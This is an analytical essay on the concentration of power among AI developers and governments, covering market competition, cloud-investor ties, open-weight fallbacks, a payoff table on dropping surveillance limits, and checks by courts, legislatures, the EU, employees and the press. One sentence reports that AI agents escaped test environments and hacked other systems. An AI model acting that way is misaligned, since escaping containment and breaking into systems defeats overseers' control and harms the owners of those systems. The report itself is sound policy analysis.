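Price competition can drive weaker developers out. Korinek and Vipra thought the market in late 2024 was close to Bertrand competition, in which companies with very similar products undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of serving one more customer. That leaves little to pay for the next round of training, so a developer needs wealthy investors or another profitable business to keep going. Low prices can therefore still lead to a market in which only a few developers survive.

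Korinek and Vipra were also concerned that the market might tip, meaning that one company's lead becomes too large for others to catch up. Their other concern was vertical integration. According to *AI monopolies*, Economic Policy's summary of their study, developers have growing reasons to combine with companies that supply chips and data or with those that sell consumer products.

So far the market has not tipped toward monopoly. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that surpassed the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's market share fell from 65% in early 2023 to 34% in early 2026, while DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13% in 18 months.

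Their prediction that the market would have few companies has held up better. The four largest still had 81% of the market in early 2026, and its HHI of 2,086 was above the American threshold for high concentration. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* calls this "moderately concentrated", a label that fits the thresholds American regulators used before 2023. The AI Now Institute noted in 2025 that the main companies had hardly changed in two years and that OpenAI and Anthropic relied on backing from larger technology companies. xAI's rise shows that a newcomer can succeed, but its founder was one of the richest people in the world.

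### Four conditions

Competition among developers limits a supplier's power over a particular government only if:

1. rivals exist for the job in question;
2. the government can switch before an interruption does serious harm;
3. the rivals do not rely on the same upstream supplier or investor;
4. at least one rival will offer different terms.

Claude has rivals in the market as a whole, but at the start of 2026 it had none on the Pentagon's classified networks. The choice of supplier also depends on the task. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), which helps governments decide whether to develop their own model, compared tasks using OpenRouter's traffic and found that a few commercial developers dominated translation, programming, and legal and health-related work. An assessor should therefore count approved suppliers separately for each function.

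Switching AI models can take anywhere from minutes to months. A programmer who uses models through a service like OpenRouter can often switch by editing one line of code. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) argues that many businesses are nevertheless locked in to a single provider, but that software which routes requests between models may make switching easier. GOV.UK Chat changed models without apparent difficulty, while the Pentagon took seven months to switch.

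Seven months would be acceptable for a tool that summarises consultation responses, because officials could read the responses themselves. It would be far too long for a system that dispatches ambulances. There, a tested copy of a three-month-old open model on the agency's own servers would be better protection than the right to buy a newer model that nobody has approved.

### Rivals that share suppliers and investors

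Developers that compete for customers often depend on the same cloud companies. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The three cloud companies had invested more than $20bn. Korinek and Vipra put Microsoft's share at close to $14bn. Amazon had announced investments of $8bn and Google at least $2bn.

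In return, the cloud companies received shares or part of the developers' revenue, along with some rights to consultation, control and exclusivity, the FTC said when it published the report. OpenAI had agreed to use Microsoft as its only cloud provider, while Anthropic had named Amazon as its main provider but also used Google. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their investor's cloud, so some of the money returned to the investor as revenue.

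All three cloud companies also compete with the developers they fund. FTC staff warned that such partnerships could affect access to computing power and engineers, but they did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

The exclusivity has since loosened. In January 2025 Microsoft allowed OpenAI to buy new computing capacity elsewhere if Microsoft declined to provide it. Microsoft gave up this right of first refusal in October 2025. At the same time, it took a stake of about 27% in the restructured OpenAI, and OpenAI committed to buying $250bn of Azure services. Within a week, OpenAI signed a $38bn contract with Amazon. That November Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5bn in Anthropic, which committed to spending $30bn on Azure.

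These changes make it harder for one cloud company to stop either developer. But OpenAI and Anthropic now share more of their suppliers and investors than they did when the FTC began its study, so a government that uses both may be less protected than it seems.

Suppose an agency keeps two models ready, each with a 5% chance of a serious interruption in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing both in the same year is:

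5% × 5% = 0.25%

Suppose an agency uses two models, each with a 5% chance of failing, and that 5% includes a 4% chance that the cloud provider they share will fail. The agency then has about a 4% chance of losing both models, so adding the second reduces its risk of losing service only from 5% to about 4%. Relying only on American developers has the same effect, because the US government could restrict all of them at once.

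### Open models and concentrated compute

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in *Nature* in 2024 that "open" AI does little on its own to disperse power. Anyone may be able to download a model, but training one takes enormous amounts of computing power, data and labour, and running one for millions of people requires chips and data centres that a few companies control. Large companies also created the main programming tools and benefit when outsiders improve systems that fit their products. Akimitsu cites the article's point that the language of openness obscures this concentration of power.

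Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers partly supports the argument that the need for compute limits the use of open models. The most common obstacle to using them was the cost of computing and other infrastructure, which 27% named. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. But the report also finds that a single server can run a model only ten points below the leader on Artificial Analysis's index. The argument is therefore much stronger for training new models or serving a whole population than for a ministry that needs a fallback for a few hundred caseworkers.

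The best reply to Widder, Whittaker and West is that nobody can recall a published model. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. If a ministry runs its own copy on its own machines, the developer cannot switch it off, change it or see what officials type. By contrast, Fable 5 disappeared worldwide within hours of the June order, which is a strong argument for keeping such a copy.

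A developer can still influence an open model's answers through its training. The ministry may not be able to check for this, because none of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with the full recipe for its training data. Mozilla's chief technology officer describes one exception, a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code.

The reply also covers only models that developers have already published. Eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of the eight. If Beijing stopped these companies from publishing, or American chip controls slowed them down, existing copies would keep working but would fall further behind. The 93-day gap was measured on one day in December, so an assessor should not assume it is permanent.

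### When companies compete for the state's favour

In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, competitors offered different terms. xAI, OpenAI and Google reportedly all accepted any lawful use of their models. This competition limited Anthropic's power over the government, but also made it easier for the government to avoid a restriction meant to protect the public from surveillance.

Competition can remove a limit that every supplier would prefer to keep. Suppose two companies are competing for a contract worth £100m in profit, and each values its limit on surveillance at £30m because the limit helps it keep staff and customers. If both keep the limit or both drop it, each has an even chance of winning. If only one drops it, that company wins.

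| | Competitor keeps its limit | Competitor drops its limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Company keeps its limit** | £50m + £30m = £80m | £30m |
| **Company drops its limit** | £100m | £50m |

The company gains £20m by dropping its limit, whatever its competitor does. Both companies therefore drop their limits and expect £50m each, although they would have expected £80m each if both had kept them. In this example, a company would keep its limit only if it valued the limit at more than £50m. Anthropic's refusal suggests that some companies do value their limits that highly, or that they expect to gain customers elsewhere.

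Several companies have relaxed their limits on military use. OpenAI removed an explicit ban on military uses from its policy in January 2024. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, and referred to global competition for AI leadership. That July, the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200m each with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic.

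The timing fits the idea that companies drop limits to win government work but does not prove it. Executives may instead have concluded, after Russia invaded Ukraine, that democracies needed better weapons. Anthropic also won an agreement of the same size while keeping its restrictions, so the Pentagon was not yet rewarding companies for having none. The evidence became much stronger in 2026, when the government punished Anthropic for refusing to drop its restrictions.

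Companies want more from governments than military contracts. AI Now argues that the industry uses the contest between the United States and China to attract public support and avoid regulation. If companies also compete for permits, chips and subsidies, officials can ask for concessions in return, and they can ask more companies when there are more competitors.

### Comparing the remedies

Governments can try to make competition more useful by buying from several suppliers, requiring systems to be portable, or building their own computing capacity.

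| Remedy | What it improves | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-supplier contracts | An approved alternative is ready before a dispute | Both suppliers may use the same cloud or answer to the same government |
| Portability rules | Moving becomes faster and cheaper | There may be no suitable supplier to move to |
| Public compute | The state can run open models on its own machines | It still needs foreign chips, and no supplier can refuse an abuse |

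A second supplier is worth paying for only if it can really take over. In the example of the agency with two models, suppose that an interruption would cost £20m and that keeping the second model ready costs £0.5m a year. If both models use the same cloud, the second cuts the annual risk by about one percentage point:

£20m × 1% = £0.2m

If the risks are independent, it cuts the annual risk by 4.75 points:

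£20m × 4.75% = £0.95m

The agency should pay for the second model only in the independent case. It should also send the second model some real work every week, because a contract that staff have never used provides little evidence that they could switch in an emergency.

Portability rules help small public bodies that have no bargaining power. Britain relies mainly on voluntary commitments by cloud companies and the European Union on law, but both cover cloud services more than AI models. An agency can usually take its instructions, test questions and records to another developer. But it generally cannot take a proprietary model it has paid to customise, because the developer keeps the weights. An agency that expects to do a lot of customising therefore has a good reason to start with an open model.

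Public compute is much better suited to running models than to competing with the leading developers. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which opened fully in 2025 and cost £225m, has 5,448 Nvidia chips roughly equivalent to the H100. By Epoch AI's estimate, Anthropic was using the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s that December:

5,448 ÷ 1,190,000 ≈ 0.5%

The Swiss consortium trained its model on public supercomputers, so governments can develop useful models without matching that scale. *Buy versus Build an LLM* advises them to focus on needs that commercial developers neglect, such as local languages and public services that require especially high trust and accountability. A machine like Isambard-AI could also run many copies of an existing open model during an emergency, if officials had arranged priority access and tested the model beforehand.

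For most agencies, the cheapest useful step is to keep a tested open-weight model on machines that their main supplier does not control. Public compute makes sense for functions that must not be interrupted, but if ministers control the machines, the model and the staff, no outside company is in a position to object to how they use them. A university or an independent public body should therefore run at least some of the public compute, with published rules on who can use it.

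## Testing the claim that law and political pluralism limit concentration

Competition does little to protect the public when every supplier accepts the same terms from the same government. Courts, legislatures and newspapers might still protect it. Some people go further and deny that a fused bloc of state and corporate power exists. They point out that governments are much stronger than companies and that officials and executives want different things. They add that democracies have pluralism, the dispersal of power among independent bodies that can check one another.

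### Whether states outmatch technology companies

In 2021, the political scientist Ian Bremmer argued in *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* that the largest technology companies held a form of sovereignty over digital space because they owned it and wrote its rules. He cited the days after a mob attacked the US Capitol that January. Without an order from Congress or a court, Facebook and Twitter suspended President Trump, and Amazon, Apple and Google removed Parler, a social network that rioters had used. Bremmer also credited Microsoft with first discovering Russian hackers in government networks, although the security company FireEye had raised the alarm.

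Stephen Walt, a Harvard scholar of international relations, replied that states would win. Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021) quotes his reasons. Companies have privileges such as limited liability only because governments grant them, and governments control the legitimate use of force. The Chinese company Huawei suddenly could not get the chips it needed because a government had decided to block the sales.

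Later events mostly favour Walt. In 2025 Meta, X and YouTube agreed to pay a total of about $60m to settle lawsuits that Trump had brought over his suspensions. The companies had a good defence, since the First Amendment restrains the government and not private companies, so they probably paid to improve relations with a president who could hurt them. The June 2026 order against Anthropic is stronger evidence. The Commerce Department took Fable offline in a day, although Bremmer had written a year earlier, in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, that no government could move fast enough to rein in AI companies.

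By then Bremmer had changed his main argument. He accepted that states had taken back some control, and warned of a "hybrid Leviathan" in which public institutions serve the goals of a small technology elite. Walt gives good reasons to think that a government would win a fight with a company, but this does not answer Bremmer's warning, because a government strong enough to command companies can also use them against other people.

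Rival aims are a better objection, because partners who distrust each other may expose or obstruct each other's abuses. Common Wealth calls the two sides "frenemies" within one ruling coalition, who sometimes strengthen each other and sometimes take each other's power. The administration kept cooperating with the industry after Trump and Musk fell out in 2025. Weeks later, its AI Action Plan offered faster permits and a review of investigations that the Federal Trade Commission had opened under President Biden. But "ruling coalition" is too strong a term for a group whose members sue and sanction each other. An assessor should ask whether the two sides disagree about the particular use that threatens the public, since officials and a supplier can fight over price and still agree about surveillance.

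### Whether slow adoption leaves time to adapt

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations take time to change how they work. Electric power barely affected productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, which gives regulators time to respond.

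The evidence on speed is ambiguous. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that people have taken up AI unusually quickly, but its effect on the wider economy has yet to appear. That could mean adoption really is slow, or that the gains come late. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers, so this exception matters more than when they wrote.

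Their argument is weakest on military AI, which matters most here and which they expressly leave out. American defence and intelligence agencies were using Claude within about a year of its general release. A government can also concentrate power before the rest of society adopts AI, since one contract can put a model in every military command.

Slow adoption also gives suppliers time to build lock-in. From the start of Britain's cloud inquiry to the deadline for a decision on Microsoft's software is 40 months, or about 3.3 years. If cloud spending kept growing at 30% a year, it would reach:

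1.3^3.3 ≈ 2.4 times its original level

Narayanan and Kapoor list concentration of power, along with mass surveillance and democratic backsliding, among the risks that become more important if AI is a normal technology. They recommend several regulators instead of a single one, so their argument depends on how well those regulators work.

### What courts, legislators and regulators have done

A check needs information about what is happening, authority to change it, enough speed to act before the damage is permanent, and independence from the people it restrains.

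| Check | Information | Authority | Speed | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Good once a case begins, unless the evidence is secret | Binding orders | Days for an emergency order, years for a final ruling | Strong |
| Congress | Can summon witnesses and see classified files | Can change laws and budgets | Usually months or years | Weaker when the president's party controls it |
| US states | Safety reports from developers | Fines on developers, but little power over federal agencies | Fast for incident reports, slow for audits | Strong, though federal officials can sue |
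| European Union | Can demand documents and test models | Large fines and limits on sales, but not for military AI | Often years | Strong, but open to American retaliation |
| Employees | Often the best | None | Days | Weak, because the company can dismiss them |
| The press | Leaks and public records | None | Weeks or years | Strong where the law protects it |

Courts have the best combination of authority and independence. A judge in California suspended most of the orders against Anthropic within a month, though an appeals court later upheld the company's other designation. Antitrust cases take much longer. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and a judge ruled in August 2024 that Google was an illegal monopolist. In September 2025 he ordered it to share some data with competitors but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI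 chatbots had begun to compete with search.

Congress has the most authority and has used little of it. House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the full House by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators had no timetable for voting on a "kill switch" bill, a ban on superintelligence or a safety bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). The safety bill's sponsors, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, were still asking their leaders for a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Nix (2026), in *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*, found little agreement on what to do.

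Congress has restrained the industry by refusing to act, however. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. Three large states have since brought in laws for frontier developers:

- California's law, in force since January 2026, requires published safety plans, incident reports within 15 days and protection for whistleblowers.
- New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers with over $500m in annual revenue to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1m.
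- Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, the first state to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These laws mainly produce information and do not limit what federal agencies do with a model. A $1m fine would have little effect on a developer with $50bn in revenue. Trump has also told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so some of them may not last.

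The European Union can impose much larger penalties. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to test general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, as The Next Web reported. For the same developer, the maximum would be:

$50bn × 3% = $1.5bn

The first test may come soon. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers these tests. The law also exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

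An earlier case suggests how long such an investigation could take and how the US might respond. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 under its rules for online platforms, and fined it €120m two years later. Within weeks the US government barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed those rules, from entering the country. The Commission remained independent enough of the company to fine it, but European officials now know that enforcing the law can bring personal sanctions.

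### What employees and the press can do

In 2018 Google employees learned that the company was helping Project Maven analyse drone footage. More than 3,000 signed a letter that began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract. By Dahl's test, the staff had power over Google, since the company had hoped for more military work. But they had almost no power over the Pentagon, and the programme continued because Palantir took Google's place.

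The restraint on Google weakened too. In 2024 the company dismissed about 50 people after protests against Project Nimbus, and in 2025 it dropped its pledge on AI weapons. Skilled engineers have the most influence when the company cannot easily replace them, so they may lose some of that influence if AI does more of their work.

Employees have since tried to influence governments as well as their employers. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 people at AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call. The fact that they spoke after the letter does not prove that it changed their minds. Congress had passed no such measure by early December.

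In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken its policies on sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said managers had objected to how he communicated with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

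Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the messages and the policies. Companies need to protect secrets, but the rules that protect them can also stop staff from telling an evaluator something important. California's whistleblower protection may not help, because it covers reports to public authorities and certain people inside the company, and METR is neither.

Journalists often supply the information that other checks depend on. Microsoft, for example, acted against Unit 8200 only after The Guardian's report. But Reuters revealed Musk's order to cut Starlink coverage near Kherson almost three years after the event, too late to help the soldiers who lost their connection. An assessor should therefore record how long an abuse lasted before anyone made it public.

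### Where secrecy and deference weaken the checks

All these checks are weakest in defence and intelligence, where governments and their suppliers are often most closely tied. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702, the foreign surveillance law. The lawyers, journalists and rights groups who brought the case could not prove that the government had intercepted their communications, because the government kept its targets secret.

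Four months later Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked files to journalists. As Common Wealth notes, the files included evidence that Google, Apple and Facebook had given the agency access to data. They also showed that it was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Senator Ron Wyden had known about the phone programme for years but could not legally describe it, so in 2011 he could only warn that people would be angry when they learned how the government interpreted the law. Congress ended the programme in 2015, after an appeals court ruled it illegal.

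Legislators therefore had the information and judges were independent, but neither stopped the programme until a leak made it public. The case also counts in favour of pluralism, since Congress and the courts did eventually act, two years after the leak and much longer after the programme began.

Judges also tend to accept what officials tell them about military risk. They have some reason to, because a judge knows less than a general about whether a system is safe in combat. But the official describing the risk may also want to win the dispute, as in Anthropic's case. Courts can reduce this problem by letting lawyers with security clearance examine secret evidence. An assessor who cannot see a file should find out whether anyone outside the executive has seen it and whether that person can order a change.

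### The case for closer union

Alexander Karp and Nicholas Zamiska, two Palantir executives, think the greater danger is that technology companies and the state are too far apart. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), they argue that talented engineers have spent decades on advertising and shopping apps while America's rivals prepared to use AI in war. They want the industry to return to the close partnership with government that produced the atomic bomb and much of early computing. In their view, engineers have a duty to help defend the country that made their success possible.

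Palantir would profit if Karp and Zamiska's argument were accepted, but that does not make it wrong. Ukraine's dependence on Starlink shows how much an army can need commercial technology. If democracies refuse to use AI in defence, their adversaries are unlikely to do the same. Karp and Zamiska also make a fair point that nobody elected the engineers who would decide which wars deserve their help.

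Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took the argument further in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the US government to take charge of the most powerful AI and thought it should, because elections, courts and a chain of command restrain a president but not the head of a start-up. This is a good reason to reject private control over military power, but a weaker reason to trust a secret government project, because secrecy keeps voters and judges from using those restraints.

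Scientists, companies and the US army built the atomic bomb together in about three years, but most of Congress did not know what it was funding, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. In 1946, after the bomb became public knowledge, Congress voted to put the programme under a civilian commission. Closer cooperation between the state and companies can be compatible with democracy, but legislators should set its limits before a project begins and give an independent body access to the secret parts.

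### The December bills and Amodei's plan

By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. Amodei had published his own plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in November.

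| Proposal | Distinctive feature | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Officials would have to decide what counts as dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before release | Officials could delay a company they dislike |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Puts government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable for some harms | Most measures would take 18 months to start |
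| Amodei's plan | Makes developers wait perhaps 60–90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | The head of a leading developer wrote it |

None of the bills would override stronger state laws. This is a considerable change from July, when the first version of the FRONTIER Act proposed uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). States could therefore still enforce their own laws if the federal regulator were weak.

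David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that established companies want rules their competitors cannot afford. It deserves a serious answer, because compliance has fixed costs. Suppose audits and testing cost every developer $20m a year. For a newcomer with $500m in revenue and a leader with $50bn, the burden would be:

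Newcomer: $20m ÷ $500m = 4%

Leader: $20m ÷ $50bn = 0.04%

The charge fits some of these measures better than others. Exempting small developers, as New York does, removes much of the problem until a company reaches the threshold. The waiting period would probably hurt the leaders most, since they have the strongest models to use for research. It could also help foreign developers who did not have to wait. The best Chinese open model is only about three months behind, so American companies could lose much of their lead during a 90-day delay.

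Amodei has an interest in rules that suit Anthropic, but he also proposes letting the government block his company's training runs. Legislators can test for regulatory capture by asking smaller developers what each measure would cost them. They can also fund some of the testing through a levy on the largest developers.

### Published rules and official discretion

Whether a licensing law limits power depends largely on how much discretion it gives officials. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor describe three features that make an intervention extraordinary and so harder to justify: it acts before harm has occurred, restricts people who would not themselves cause the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government.

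The June order against Anthropic had all three features. Lutnick acted on a possible danger, restricted the developer instead of the hackers, and used a private letter. The MONITOR Act would have the first two, but Congress would have debated it in public and could amend it. Hashim and colleagues observe that it would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Formalising it could be an improvement if the law defined which models it covered, set deadlines for decisions and let companies appeal. Officials currently apply an unpublished testing framework.

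Narayanan and Kapoor fear that governments would gain permanent control over what people may build and publish. They would rather invest in resilience, such as better computer security for hospitals and power grids, because developers would not need permission to release a model. But they admit that this requires many agencies to coordinate, which the US government does badly. Slow legislation is part of the reason presidents use orders and letters. The White House's SI Force, for example, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, while the bills in Congress await a vote. An assessor should check which law, if any, allows officials to enforce that deadline.

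*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) suggests building checks and balances among the public, the state, companies and AI systems themselves, which it treats as a fourth kind of actor. Including the public is useful because a contest between officials and companies can easily leave it out. Treating AI as a separate actor is riskier because it may distract attention from the people who can change or stop the system.

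A published rule can still favour the government's allies if the body applying it is not independent. All three bills would place the regulator in the Commerce Department, which sent the June letter and holds the government's shares in Intel. An independent commission would be safer. It should have members from both parties, and the president should not be able to dismiss them over a decision. The commission should publish its reasons, apart from details that would help attackers, and a court should be able to review an urgent ban within days.
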